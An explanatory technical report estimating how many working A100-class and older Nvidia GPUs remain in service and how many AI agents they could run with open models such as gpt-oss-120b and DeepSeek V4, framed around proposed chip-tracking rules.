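# How many AI agents could run on older, untracked GPUs

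## What is being counted, and how does a GPU serve an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, between steps. Agents run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications in parallel, and mostly on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The number of agents that a stock of GPUs could run at once depends on how many of the chips still work, how fast each one runs a particular model, how much memory an agent uses, and how much of the stock an operator could obtain.

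Proposals to track AI chips apply when chips are sold or transferred. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act (House Rules Committee, 2026) would require a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, starting no later than a year after enactment. Such a rule would not cover a chip that is already in a data centre and stays there. Nvidia sold millions of chips before anyone proposed such rules, and many of them can run open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download.

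### The chips

The "older fleet" means working data-centre GPUs of the A100 generation (2020) and earlier, including the A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for export to China. An "untracked" GPU is one sold without any register or location check that would tell an authority where it is now. A university that bought A100s in 2021 knows which room they are in, but a regulator would have to ask the university, so those GPUs are untracked even though they aren't hidden.

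The table covers the versions that plug into multi-GPU server boards. The figures for the V100 and A100 come from NVIDIA data sheets (NVIDIA, 2019; NVIDIA, 2021, respectively), and those for the A800 and H100 are commonly published figures. One TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second, here on 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Arithmetic | Link to neighbouring chips |
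|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16 or 32 GB | 900 GB/s | 125 TFLOPS | 300 GB/s |
| A100 40 GB | 40 GB | 1,555 GB/s | 312 TFLOPS | 600 GB/s |
| A100 80 GB | 80 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 312 TFLOPS | 600 GB/s |
| A800 80 GB | 80 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 312 TFLOPS | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 989 TFLOPS | 900 GB/s |

The A100 data sheet also lists 624 TFLOPS, but that figure applies only with "sparsity", a shortcut for models in which many weights are zero. Using it for an ordinary model overstates the GPU's peak speed by a factor of two.

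Analysts often convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, and the result depends heavily on which specification they compare. An 80 GB A100 is equivalent to 0.32 of an H100 by arithmetic speed and 0.61 by memory bandwidth. For the V100, the ratios are 0.13 and 0.27. A hundred thousand A100s therefore count as 32,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed or 61,000 by bandwidth. The larger figure is usually more accurate for generating text, which relies heavily on bandwidth.

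Number formats also matter. The V100's matrix units handle only one 16-bit format, while the A100's add a second 16-bit format and 8-bit and 4-bit integers (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility [ALCF], 2021). Neither chip handles FP8 or FP4, the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats in which developers now ship many open models. An older chip can still store 4-bit weights and expand them to 16 bits just before multiplying. This saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic, and someone has to write software to do it. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models, and its developers wrote their first version for DeepSeek's V4 models mainly for Hopper and Blackwell, the two Nvidia generations that followed the A100.

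### One step of an agent

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. Its first request contains the instructions, a description of the tools and perhaps some source code, all split into tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes (about three quarters of an English word each). The server first reads this input, a phase called prefill. It can process all the input tokens in parallel, so the speed of prefill is limited by how fast the GPU can do arithmetic. Prefill takes roughly two operations per parameter (model weight) per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and an input of 10,000 tokens, that is 160 trillion operations, which take an A100 half a second at its peak rate.

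The server writes the answer one token at a time, in a step called decode, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again. At two bytes per parameter, the same model's weights take up 16 GB. An 80 GB A100 needs about 8 milliseconds to fetch that much, which limits the output to roughly 127 tokens per second. The multiplications for one token take about a twentieth of a millisecond, so the arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the time.

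The server stores intermediate results for the whole context in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. (KV stands for "keys" and "values", the two vectors that each layer keeps for each token.) In *Behind the Stack, Ep 2*, Dborin (2025) calculates how many tokens fit in the cache on an 80 GB A100 running the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The weights take 16 GB, leaving 64 GB for the cache. Each token takes about 0.00013 GB, so the chip can hold about 492,000 tokens, enough for 49 users with 10,000 tokens each or four users with 100,000 each.

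Agents fall at the long end of that range. When the model writes a tool call, such as a command to run the tests, an outside program executes it while the model waits. The result then goes into the context, and the next turn starts. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) points out that every tool result stays in the context and each later token must attend to all of it. If the server kept the cache during the pause, it has to read only the new text. If it dropped the cache to make room for another user, it must reread the whole context, which takes an A100 at least five seconds for 100,000 tokens on the example model.

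SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The median request in them has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. These sessions represent heavy use, since the selection leaves out those with fewer than 20 requests, and an operator with old hardware would probably keep contexts shorter. Still, an agent's typical request has a very long input and a short reply.

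Model design can shrink the cache considerably. According to vLLM's estimate, a million-token session on DeepSeek V4 needs 9.62 GiB of cache at 16-bit precision, compared with 83.9 GiB for a model with the same number of layers and its predecessor's design. DeepSeek V4 therefore needs about 10 kilobytes per token, a thirteenth of what the far smaller Llama model needs.

### Batching, and models made of experts

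A chip that spends its time fetching weights for one user can serve others simultaneously with little slowdown. The server batches the requests that are waiting for their next token, fetches the weights once and applies them to every request. On the A100, the batch would have to reach around 150 requests before the arithmetic took as long as the fetching.

Dborin's example never gets that far, because the memory is full at 49 users. The users' caches also slow the chip down, since it has to read all of them at every step. With 49 full contexts, it reads 80 GB per step instead of 16, which takes 39 milliseconds. Each user then gets about 25 tokens per second at best, while the chip as a whole produces about 1,250. Compared with serving a single user, total output is ten times higher, but the speed per user is about a fifth of what it was. Every estimate of how many agents a GPU can serve assumes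 some trade-off between the two, set by the speed target, which is the lowest output speed per agent that the operator will accept.

Most large open models are now mixtures of experts. They split most of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of its 128 experts per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 6 of 384, plus one that all tokens share, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, which are the ones used to process that token. The memory required depends on the total number of parameters, because the next token may need any expert, so all of them must be loaded.

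This makes such models efficient to run on old chips with plenty of memory, but the tokens in a batch use different experts. If gpt-oss-120b routed tokens evenly across experts, a single token would use 3% of the experts in a layer and a batch of 32 would use about 64%. Adding tokens to a small batch therefore requires extra fetching, and additional tokens require almost no extra fetching only once the batch already uses most of the experts.

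### Three reference models

The worked examples use three open models of very different sizes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the parameter count for the first, and the technical report by DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, gives the counts for the other two. The last column is the size of the weights divided by 80 GB and rounded up, with no allowance for the KV cache.

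| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights | Fewest 80 GB A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 65 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 167 GB | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 893 GB | 12 |

OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on one 80 GB GPU and gives its size as 60.8 GiB, or 65 GB in the decimal units of the chip table. The V4 Flash figure is for the 31 July 2026 release and comes from *DeepSeek V4 Flash Hardware Requirements* (2026) by Yotta Labs, a cloud vendor. That release has 304 billion parameters because DeepSeek added a small module that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check. For V4 Pro, vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists about 865 GB for the April preview and about 893 GB for the August release, which also has a drafting module. A figure of 960 GB also circulates and appears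 once in the same guide, but the smaller numbers are for specific checkpoints.

A standard A100 server has eight GPUs, so with 80 GB chips it has 640 GB of memory. That is more than enough for V4 Flash, but V4 Pro needs two such servers with a fast connection between them. Eight V100s with 32 GB each could hold V4 Flash with about 90 GB to spare. A single 40 GB A100 cannot hold even the smallest of the three models.

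None of these is the newest of its kind. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists its size as roughly 511 GB, so it would still fit on one server of 80 GB A100s.

### Four quantities and two equations

If a server with eight chips writes 2,000 tokens per second in total (an invented figure, chosen for easy arithmetic), it produces 173 million output tokens over a day of 86,400 seconds. In SemiAnalysis' recorded sessions, the median input is 320 times the median output, so a daily total that includes input can be hundreds of times larger for the same work.

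If the operator's speed target is 20 tokens per second, the server can generate tokens for 100 requests at once. It can support more than 100 concurrent agents, because an agent that is waiting for a tool still has an open session. If the model is reading or writing for half of each session (a generating share of one half), the server can carry 200 agents, provided that their caches fit in memory. This calculation ignores reading time. But an agent may also start subagents that work in parallel, and SemiAnalysis notes that 50 live agents can then have more than 50 requests in progress.

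Two hundred agents running around the clock put in 4,800 agent-hours a day, which measures running time rather than work done. Converting this to human-equivalent working hours requires knowing how many tokens the model spends, failed attempts included, on work that would take a person an hour. At 100,000 tokens per human hour, the server delivers 1,728 human-equivalent hours a day, and at a million it delivers 173. The hardware does not determine the number of tokens needed, which can change quickly. V4 Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of software-engineering agents, rose from 12.8 in the April preview to 62.7 in the August release, according to vLLM's guide, while the weights grew by 3%.

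For a whole fleet, two equations carry the calculation:

Tokens per day = working chips × usable share × tokens per second per chip × 86,400

Concurrent agents = working chips × usable share × agents per chip at the speed target

In symbols, with N for the working chips, u for the usable share, r for tokens per second per chip, s for the speed target and a(s) for the agents that one chip can carry at that speed:

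T = N × u × r × 86,400

A = N × u × a(s)

The usable share is the fraction of the working fleet's serving capacity that an operator could use, after accounting for losses to idle time, scattered sites and chips already in use. The invented server has r = 250 and a(20) = 25. With a usable share of one half, a thousand such chips would generate 10.8 billion tokens a day and serve 12,500 agents.

N and u enter both equations in the same way, so a factor-of-two error in either doubles or halves both answers. The other two inputs, r and a(s), are harder because both depend on batch size. In Dborin's example, the chip serves 49 users and generates 1,250 tokens per second in total if each user needs 25 tokens per second. If each user needs 60, it serves 13 users and generates about 800. The same chips therefore cannot deliver a high daily total and a high speed per agent at the same time, and an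 estimate that takes r from one operating point and a(s) from another combines figures that no fleet could achieve together.

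## How many A100-class and older chips are still in service?

Both equations start with N, the number of working chips. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter but does not consistently break it down by chip, and no owner has to report when a GPU stops working. Estimating N therefore requires estimating both how many chips Nvidia sold and what fraction of them still work.

### From revenue to chips

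Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, has the most detailed public estimates of chip sales in its open database, *AI Chip Sales*. The estimates for Nvidia go back only to 2022. Epoch AI takes the revenue Nvidia reports for "compute" (chips and servers, without networking), splits it between products using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each product's share by an average price.

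In fiscal year 2023, for example, which ran from February 2022 to January 2023, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $15.0 billion, of which compute made up $11.3 billion. Software and cloud services account for perhaps 3% of compute revenue, which leaves $11.0 billion for hardware. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that Nvidia had shipped about 57,000 H100s by the end of January 2023, which account for $1.7 billion at $29,600 each. The remaining $9.3 billion came from A100s and A800s. Epoch AI puts their price at $10,000 to $15,000. At the geometric mean of about $12,200, Nvidia would have sold about 760,000 of them, and the full price range gives 620,000 to 930,000.

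Price is the weakest input. Press reports from 2023 put a single A100 at around $10,000, but Nvidia's own eight-GPU server launched at $199,000, or about $25,000 per GPU. If Nvidia had sold most A100s in its own servers, the count would fall by about half. Most buyers seem to have bought their servers from other manufacturers, such as Dell and Supermicro, in which case Nvidia received only the price of the chips. The method does reasonably well for Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation). Nvidia said it had sold 4 million of them outside China by October 2025, and Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million. Nvidia has not disclosed a similar figure for the A100.

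The January 2026 version of Epoch AI's data gives these totals:

| Chip | Feb–Dec 2022 | 2023 | Total | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 702,000 | 193,000 | 896,000 | 688,000 to 1,164,000 |
| A800 | 28,000 | 93,000 | 121,000 | 93,000 to 158,000 |

The last column adds up the quarterly percentiles, which is correct only if the errors in all quarters are in the same direction. They probably are, because most of the uncertainty comes from a price that applies to every quarter. January 2022 is missing because it belongs to the previous fiscal year. At the pace of the following two months, it would add about 74,000 A100s.

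### The years before 2022

These estimates begin after Nvidia had sold nearly all its V100s and had been selling A100s for a year and a half. An older analysis by Epoch AI covers the earlier period, but it gives computing power instead of numbers of chips. Epoch AI started with a list of known AI clusters, worked out what their GPUs cost, scaled the result up to match Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and subtracted chips it assumed had failed.

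Dividing a generation's total computing power by the peak 16-bit speed of one chip gives the number of chips. Volta, the V100's generation, peaked at 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second in early 2021, equivalent to 880,000 V100s. Ampere, the A100's generation, stood at 3.1 × 10²⁰ in the first quarter of 2022, equivalent to 990,000 A100s. Epoch AI assumed a three-month delay between sale and first use, so the Ampere figure covers chips sold by the end of 2021. Pascal, the generation before Volta, amounted to 2% of Volta's peak, which is small enough to ignore.

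These counts are probably too high. The two analyses overlap in 2022, when the older one implies sales of 1.7 million Ampere chips and the newer one gives about 800,000 A100s and A800s, including January. The gap is most likely due to how they estimate prices. In the older analysis, Epoch AI assumed that a GPU's price falls by 30% every year after launch, so the same amount of money buys twice as many A100s after two years. The newer analysis uses reported prices, which fell much less.

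If that explains the whole gap, the overcount is smaller closer to the launch date, falling from a factor of 2.1 in 2022 to 1.5 in 2021 and almost nothing in 2020. Correcting each year separately gives 730,000 A100s sold by the end of 2021. The uncorrected total of 990,000 can serve as a high estimate, and dividing it by 2.1 gives a low estimate of 470,000. The V100 has no newer estimate to compare with. Dividing its total by 2.1 would give 420,000, and 600,000 is a reasonable middle value. The V100 figures for the years before 2019 are especially rough, because the list of clusters aims to cover only the largest ones from that period.

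| Chips sold | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.42 million | 0.60 million | 0.88 million |
| A100, to January 2022 | 0.53 million | 0.80 million | 1.09 million |
| A100, from February 2022 | 0.69 million | 0.90 million | 1.16 million |
| A800 | 0.09 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million |

The central estimate of the A100 total is 1.7 million. The table leaves out the cheaper data-centre cards Nvidia also sold in these years, most of which have too little memory or bandwidth to add much.

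### Failed, scrapped or sold on

A failed GPU may work again after a restart or repair, and it leaves the fleet only if nobody can or will fix it. An owner may also scrap a working chip because a newer one would make better use of the space and power. A resold chip stays in the fleet but becomes harder to find. Published failure rates usually mix permanent and temporary failures and leave out scrapping.

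The largest study of A100s shows how misleading such a rate can be. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) analysed 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s in total. They found 6.50 failures per thousand server-days in the larger cluster and 2.34 in the smaller. With eight GPUs per server, the first figure equals 0.3 failures per GPU per year, which could easily be mistaken for 30% of GPUs permanently failing each year.

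Kokolis and colleagues counted interruptions to jobs running on more than 128 GPUs. They recorded a failure when a server dropped out or when a critical health check failed around the time the job died. Network links and file systems caused many of these failures, and in late 2023 the main cause was a driver bug. Servers returned to service once they passed their checks. To estimate how many GPUs survive, we would need to know how many Meta replaced, but the paper reports only that the larger cluster's replacement rate was about three times the smaller one's.

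*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on permanent losses. It covers 895 days of operation, from October 2022 to March 2025, for the 448 A100s in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The GPUs had 34 memory errors that the hardware could not correct on the fly, and each time the chip replaced the faulty row of memory with a spare. GPUs lost contact with their servers ten times. On average, servers were available 99.4% of the time, equivalent to about nine minutes of downtime a day.

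An earlier round of the same work covered 848 Ampere GPUs over roughly 855 days, including the period when the operators were still testing the machine. Six GPUs had double-bit memory errors, four had failed repairs of this kind, and four had errors that spread beyond the program using the memory. Cui and colleagues think the operators replaced most of the GPUs in the first two groups. Even if these were 14 different GPUs and all failed permanently, the loss would be 0.7% a year. That figure covers only memory faults, and Delta is one well-maintained machine with fairly young chips. Allowing 1% a year for permanent failures of all kinds seems reasonable for chips in similar conditions.

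*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites a much higher rate from IBM, which reported failures of 2–5% a month in two of its AI systems. Many of those failures required a repair by the vendor. A cloud firm with a service contract gets those machines back, but someone who bought ten-year-old servers at auction may lose them permanently.

Older chips have a worse reliability record. The Titan supercomputer ran 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019, and they lasted about 2.8 years on average before a failure. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses that result to set depreciation at 30% a year for all computing hardware. At that rate, only a quarter of the A100s from mid-2022 would be left today. But Titan's GPUs were several generations older than the A100, and the replacements its operators installed in 2017 lasted longer.

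In its older analysis, Epoch AI assumed that GPUs last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The five-year figure is a compromise between failure data from the Titan supercomputer and from a Meta training run on H100s, which had the equivalent of one failure per GPU every nine years. Epoch AI notes that these failures did not necessarily destroy the chips, so both sets of data give only a lower bound on how long a GPU lasts.

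### Why owners retire working chips

The main reason to replace an A100 is its electricity use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts a server's power draw at 812.5 watts per A100, and at 1,833 watts per GPU for the GB200, a system from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. A Blackwell GPU does about eight times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an A100, so a site with a fixed power supply could do 3.6 times as much by replacing its A100s with GB200s. Large cloud firms that are short of power therefore have a good reason to replace theirs.

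Owners have less reason to destroy A100s. According to Epoch AI, A100s seem to have sold for about half their original price two years after release. If prices kept falling by 30% a year, a $12,000 chip would still sell for about $2,000 after five years. Running it around the clock uses 7,100 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $700 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. Anyone with spare power would gain by keeping the chip on if its work was worth more than the cost of running it.

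A company may write a server off over five or six years, but a GPU with a book value of zero runs as fast as a new one of the same model, so accounting rules are little guide to how many older chips are still in service. Epoch AI gives a typical lifespan of three to six years for data-centre GPUs. Its database doesn't subtract retired chips. This probably has little effect on the total stock, because sales have grown so fast, but the effect could be much larger for A100s alone. There is no published count of scrapped A100s, and this is the largest gap in the estimate.

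If chips leave service only through permanent failure, at 1% a year, 95% of A100s and 96% of A800s are still in service in December 2026. If Epoch AI's five-year average life is right and covers scrapping too, 54% of A100s and 82% of A800s are. These figures can serve as upper and lower bounds.

For the V100, the five-year life leaves 8% in service, because most of these chips are now more than six years old. That seems too low, because in Epoch AI's own series Volta's computing power falls by 26% from its peak by late 2023 and then stays level through 2024. The remaining 74% can serve as the high value, although it doesn't account for retirements in the two years since. The central values below are midpoints, chosen by judgement.

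| Share still working | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 8% | 41% | 74% |
| A100 | 54% | 75% | 95% |
| A800 | 82% | 89% | 96% |

### Who has them

Public records cover only a small part of the fleet. Meta's two clusters hold 24,000 A100s, or 1.4% of the central estimate of A100 sales. Delta's 448 are typical of what a university centre might own. When Epoch AI compared its list of known clusters with Nvidia's revenue, the list accounted for about 20% of the spending. The rest went to sites too small for such a list or that nobody has described publicly.

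Large cloud firms probably hold the biggest share, but none of the sources breaks down A100s by owner. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its capacity on long contracts, so it uses the same chips for several years.

China's share is easier to estimate because Nvidia made the A800 for that market. Besides the 121,000 A800s, Chinese companies could buy ordinary A100s until the United States restricted exports in October 2022. China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales while the A800 was on the market. If its share was the same before that, Chinese buyers also received about 260,000 A100s, for a total of nearly 400,000, or a fifth of all A100s and A800s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives China a smaller share of AI hardware in general, about 10% of the computing power installed since 2022, including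 chips that China makes itself.

Small cloud companies and private buyers are the least documented owners. Epoch AI estimates that second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of Nvidia's total computing power, assuming that owners sell after three years. The share is this small because new chips provide most of the total. Among A100s, which are all at least three years old, the resold share could be far larger. Resale can also inflate the count, since the same GPU may be counted in one cluster and again in another, and cluster closures get less attention than openings.

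Companies have much of the information that is missing from the public record. Meta must know how many GPUs it replaced, because its engineers calculated the ratio between the two clusters. Nvidia and the server makers know their first customers, and cloud firms keep lists of their equipment. An authority with the power to demand those records could locate a large part of the fleet without technical tracking. It would be most likely to lose track of chips after a resale, when each seller knows only the next buyer. There may be nobody who knows the location of every chip that has been resold several times.

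### The fleet in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by peak 8-bit speed. An A100 can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an H100 can do 1,979 trillion, so an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100. A V100 has to do this work at its 16-bit speed, so it counts as 0.06.

| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Memory size |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 32 GB | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
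| A100 40 GB | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| A100 or A800 80 GB | 0.32 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

With the central sales and survival figures, about 1.38 million A100s and A800s and 250,000 V100s still work. If all the A100s and A800s are 80 GB versions, they amount to 450,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic, 900,000 by bandwidth and 1.47 million by memory size. The same fleet thus looks three times as large by one specification as by another. Which one applies depends on whether reading, writing or memory is the bottleneck. (Measured serving speed gives a fourth ratio, which no specification predicts exactly.)

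The fleet's share of the world total depends less on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts that total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents by arithmetic, so the older fleet makes up at most 3%. By bandwidth, the fleet has about 3 million of the 68 to 75 million terabytes per second that Epoch AI estimates for all AI chips shipped since 2022, or 4.0–4.4%. Switching from arithmetic to bandwidth doubles the fleet's H100-equivalents but raises its share by less than half, because other chips also count as more H100-equivalents by bandwidth.

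According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had sold 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Each has at least 80 GB of memory, so the older fleet holds at most about 17% of the two groups' combined memory. Its share of the world total must be much lower, because many of the newer GPUs have far more than 80 GB and the comparison leaves out chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

All these shares are also shrinking fast. Epoch AI reports that shipments of TPUs, Google's in-house AI chips, equaled 2 million H100s in arithmetic performance in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than four times the capacity of the entire older fleet by the same measure.

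The mix of memory sizes could matter more than any of these percentages. Epoch AI assumes that most A100s sold were the 80 GB version, but gives no split. Meta's clusters use 80 GB chips, while Delta uses 40 GB ones. If half the A100s and A800s were 40 GB versions, the fleet's memory would fall from 1.47 million H100-equivalents to 1.13 million. A single 40 GB chip also could not run even gpt-oss-120b.

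### Low, central and high counts

Multiplying each sales figure by the matching survival rate gives the number of working chips. The last three rows again assume that every A100 and A800 has 80 GB.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.03 million | 0.25 million | 0.65 million |
| A100 | 0.66 million | 1.27 million | 2.14 million |
| A800 | 0.08 million | 0.11 million | 0.15 million |
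| **All working chips** | **0.8 million** | **1.6 million** | **2.9 million** |
| H100-equivalents by 8-bit arithmetic | 0.23 million | 0.45 million | 0.76 million |
| H100-equivalents by bandwidth | 0.46 million | 0.90 million | 1.57 million |
| H100-equivalents by memory size | 0.75 million | 1.47 million | 2.55 million |

The low column combines several unfavourable assumptions and the high column several favourable ones, so the true number probably lies well inside that range. It could still fall outside it. Epoch AI's older series, taken at face value, would put 3.3 million Volta and Ampere chips in service at the end of 2024. But large-scale scrapping since then could have pushed the number below 0.8 million without any public record.

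## How many tokens can an older server produce with a given open model?

Besides the number of working chips, the first equation includes r, the tokens per second that each chip produces. A chip's specifications set an upper limit on r. The natural unit for the calculation is a standard server with eight 80 GB A100s, which together have 640 GB of memory, 16.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 2,496 TFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic.

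### The time for one decoding step

GPUs can fetch weights and caches at the same time as they multiply, so the slower of the two sets the pace. The chips also have to exchange partial results, and they mostly wait while they do. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, builds a detailed model on this reasoning. A simplified version is enough here:

Step time = the larger of (W + b × K) / B and 2 × P × b / C, plus communication

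W is the number of bytes of weights the server reads in the step, b is the batch size, and K is the number of bytes of cache it reads per request. B is the memory bandwidth, P the number of active parameters and C the arithmetic speed. The factor of 2 is there because each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token. Dividing b by the step time gives the server's output in tokens per second.

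For a dense model (one without experts) with 16-bit weights and contexts short enough to ignore the cache, W is 2 × P bytes, so fetching takes 2P/B and arithmetic takes 2Pb/C. The two are equal when b = C/B, which for an A100 is 312 trillion divided by 2.039 trillion, or 153. The size of the model and the number of chips both cancel out. Below a batch of 153, an extra request adds almost nothing to the step time, so total output grows in proportion to the batch. Above 153, step time grows in proportion to the batch, so total output stays flat.

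*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a dense model with 70 billion parameters. Its weights take up 140 GB, so the bandwidth of one A100 allows about 14 tokens per second for a single user (although the model needs two chips to fit in memory). On the eight-GPU server, the same model could produce at most 117 tokens per second at a batch size of 1, about 3,700 at 32, and about 17,800 at 153 or more.

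Storing the weights in 4 bits lowers the crossover to about 40, because the server fetches about a quarter of the bytes but does the same arithmetic. Real chips also seem to reach the crossover at smaller batch sizes than their specifications imply. The H100's specifications give a crossover of 295, but *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts it between 25 and 49 for dense models. If the A100's crossover is lower by the same proportion, extra requests would start to slow the server noticeably at a batch size of 13 to 25.

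Long contexts have the opposite effect, because the cache to be fetched grows with the batch. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that at large batches the attention calculation, which reads the cache, saturates memory bandwidth and leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. If the cache per request is large enough, there is no crossover.

### Why mixtures of experts gain less from small batches

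For a mixture-of-experts model, W depends on the batch. Suppose the router picks k of E experts for each token. The probability that one token skips a particular expert is 1 − k/E, and the probability that all b tokens skip it is (1 − k/E)^b. The expected share of experts that the server has to read is therefore:

Share read = 1 − (1 − k/E)^b

The 64% given earlier for gpt-oss-120b at a batch of 32 is 1 − (31/32)^32.

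| Model | Experts per token | Batch of 1 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 128 | 3.1% | 64% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6 of 256 | 2.3% | 53% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 of 384 | 1.6% | 40% | 98% |

At short contexts, raising the batch size from 1 to 32 multiplies a dense model's output by 32. It multiplies gpt-oss-120b's maximum output by only 3.8, because the server reads eight times as many bytes per step. The maximum rises by a factor of 5.8 for V4 Flash and 5.3 for V4 Pro. The same limit applies to newer models such as V4.1 Flash, which also uses 6 of 384 experts, according to vLLM.

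The formula assumes that the router chooses experts evenly and independently for each token. *MoESD* (2025) derives the same expression and argues that even use is a reasonable assumption for well-trained models. If the agents in a batch do similar work, their tokens may favour the same experts, and the server would then read fewer experts than the formula predicts. The formula also doesn't cover experts that every token uses, such as the shared one in the DeepSeek models, so these are counted with the weights that the server reads at every step.

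These models gain more at large batch sizes. Each token uses so few parameters that the server is still far from its arithmetic limit when a batch already uses nearly all the experts. At short contexts, it reaches that limit at a batch size of about 950 for gpt-oss-120b, 940 for V4 Flash and 1,360 for V4 Pro.

### Do the three models fit, and how much do they read?

The figures below assume that expert weights stay in 4-bit form in memory and that everything else, including the cache, uses 16 bits. They also assume that someone has written software to run each model in this form on older chips.

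Such software exists for V4 Flash on the A100. FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models, lists a converted version for A100s and A800s that takes up about 173 GB, and recommends running it on a server with eight 80 GB chips. The conversion is slightly larger than the original because the weights outside the experts grow from 8 bits to 16. The August release of V4 Pro has 1.65 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). Converting it the same way would bring it to about 920 GB, which would still fit on two servers.

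The next table separates the weights that the server reads at every step from the expert weights, of which it reads the share given by the formula. For the DeepSeek models, the split follows from the layer and expert sizes in the technical report. This split leaves out the drafting modules, which are optional. The last column assumes a context of 30,000 tokens per request.

| Model | Servers needed | Read at every step | All experts | Cache read per request |
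|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 3.1 GB | 61 GB | 1.11 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 | 13 GB | 147 GB | 0.06 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 50 GB | 822 GB | 0.10 GB |

The smallest model, gpt-oss-120b, has by far the largest cache. According to OpenAI, half of its 36 layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, but the other 18 attend to the whole context. Each of those 18 stores 2,048 bytes per token, for a total of 37 kilobytes per token. DeepSeek compresses the cache in its V4 models. About half the layers keep one entry for every 4 tokens, and nearly all the others keep one for every 128. At each step, the layers with one entry for every 4 tokens read a small index of all their entries, but read only the most relevant entries in full: 512 in V4 Flash and 1,024 in V4 Pro.

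### Ceilings for an A100 server

For V4 Flash at a batch size of 32, the server reads 53% of the experts (78 GB), 13 GB of other weights and 2 GB of cache, or 93 GB in total. At 16.3 TB/s, this takes 5.7 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.3 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Thirty-two tokens every 5.7 milliseconds is 5,600 tokens per second, or about 480 million a day.

The table gives the results for all three models, without accounting for communication or inefficiency. The V4 Pro figures are for two servers working together.

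| Model | Batch | Tokens/s, short contexts | Tokens/s, 30,000-token contexts | Tokens/day, 30,000-token contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 3,300 | 2,700 | 230 million |
| | 32 | 12,400 | 6,700 | 580 million |
| | 256 | 65,000 | 12,000 | 1.04 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 | 990 | 990 | 85 million |
| | 32 | 5,700 | 5,600 | 480 million |
| | 256 | 26,000 | 23,800 | 2.05 billion |
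| DeepSeek V4 Pro (two servers) | 1 | 520 | 520 | 45 million |
| | 32 | 2,800 | 2,800 | 240 million |
| | 256 | 9,700 | 9,400 | 820 million |

Memory bandwidth limits output in all nine cases. At short contexts and a batch of 256, output falls roughly in proportion to the model's total size. V4 Pro has 14 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b and produces about a thirteenth as many tokens per server. The active parameters matter more at a batch of 1, when the server reads little else from memory.

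Long contexts can reverse this order. With 30,000 tokens per request and a batch of 256, V4 Flash produces twice as many tokens as gpt-oss-120b, even though V4 Flash has more than twice as many parameters. With these settings, gpt-oss-120b spends four fifths of each step reading cache. Assuming short contexts would overstate its output more than fivefold.

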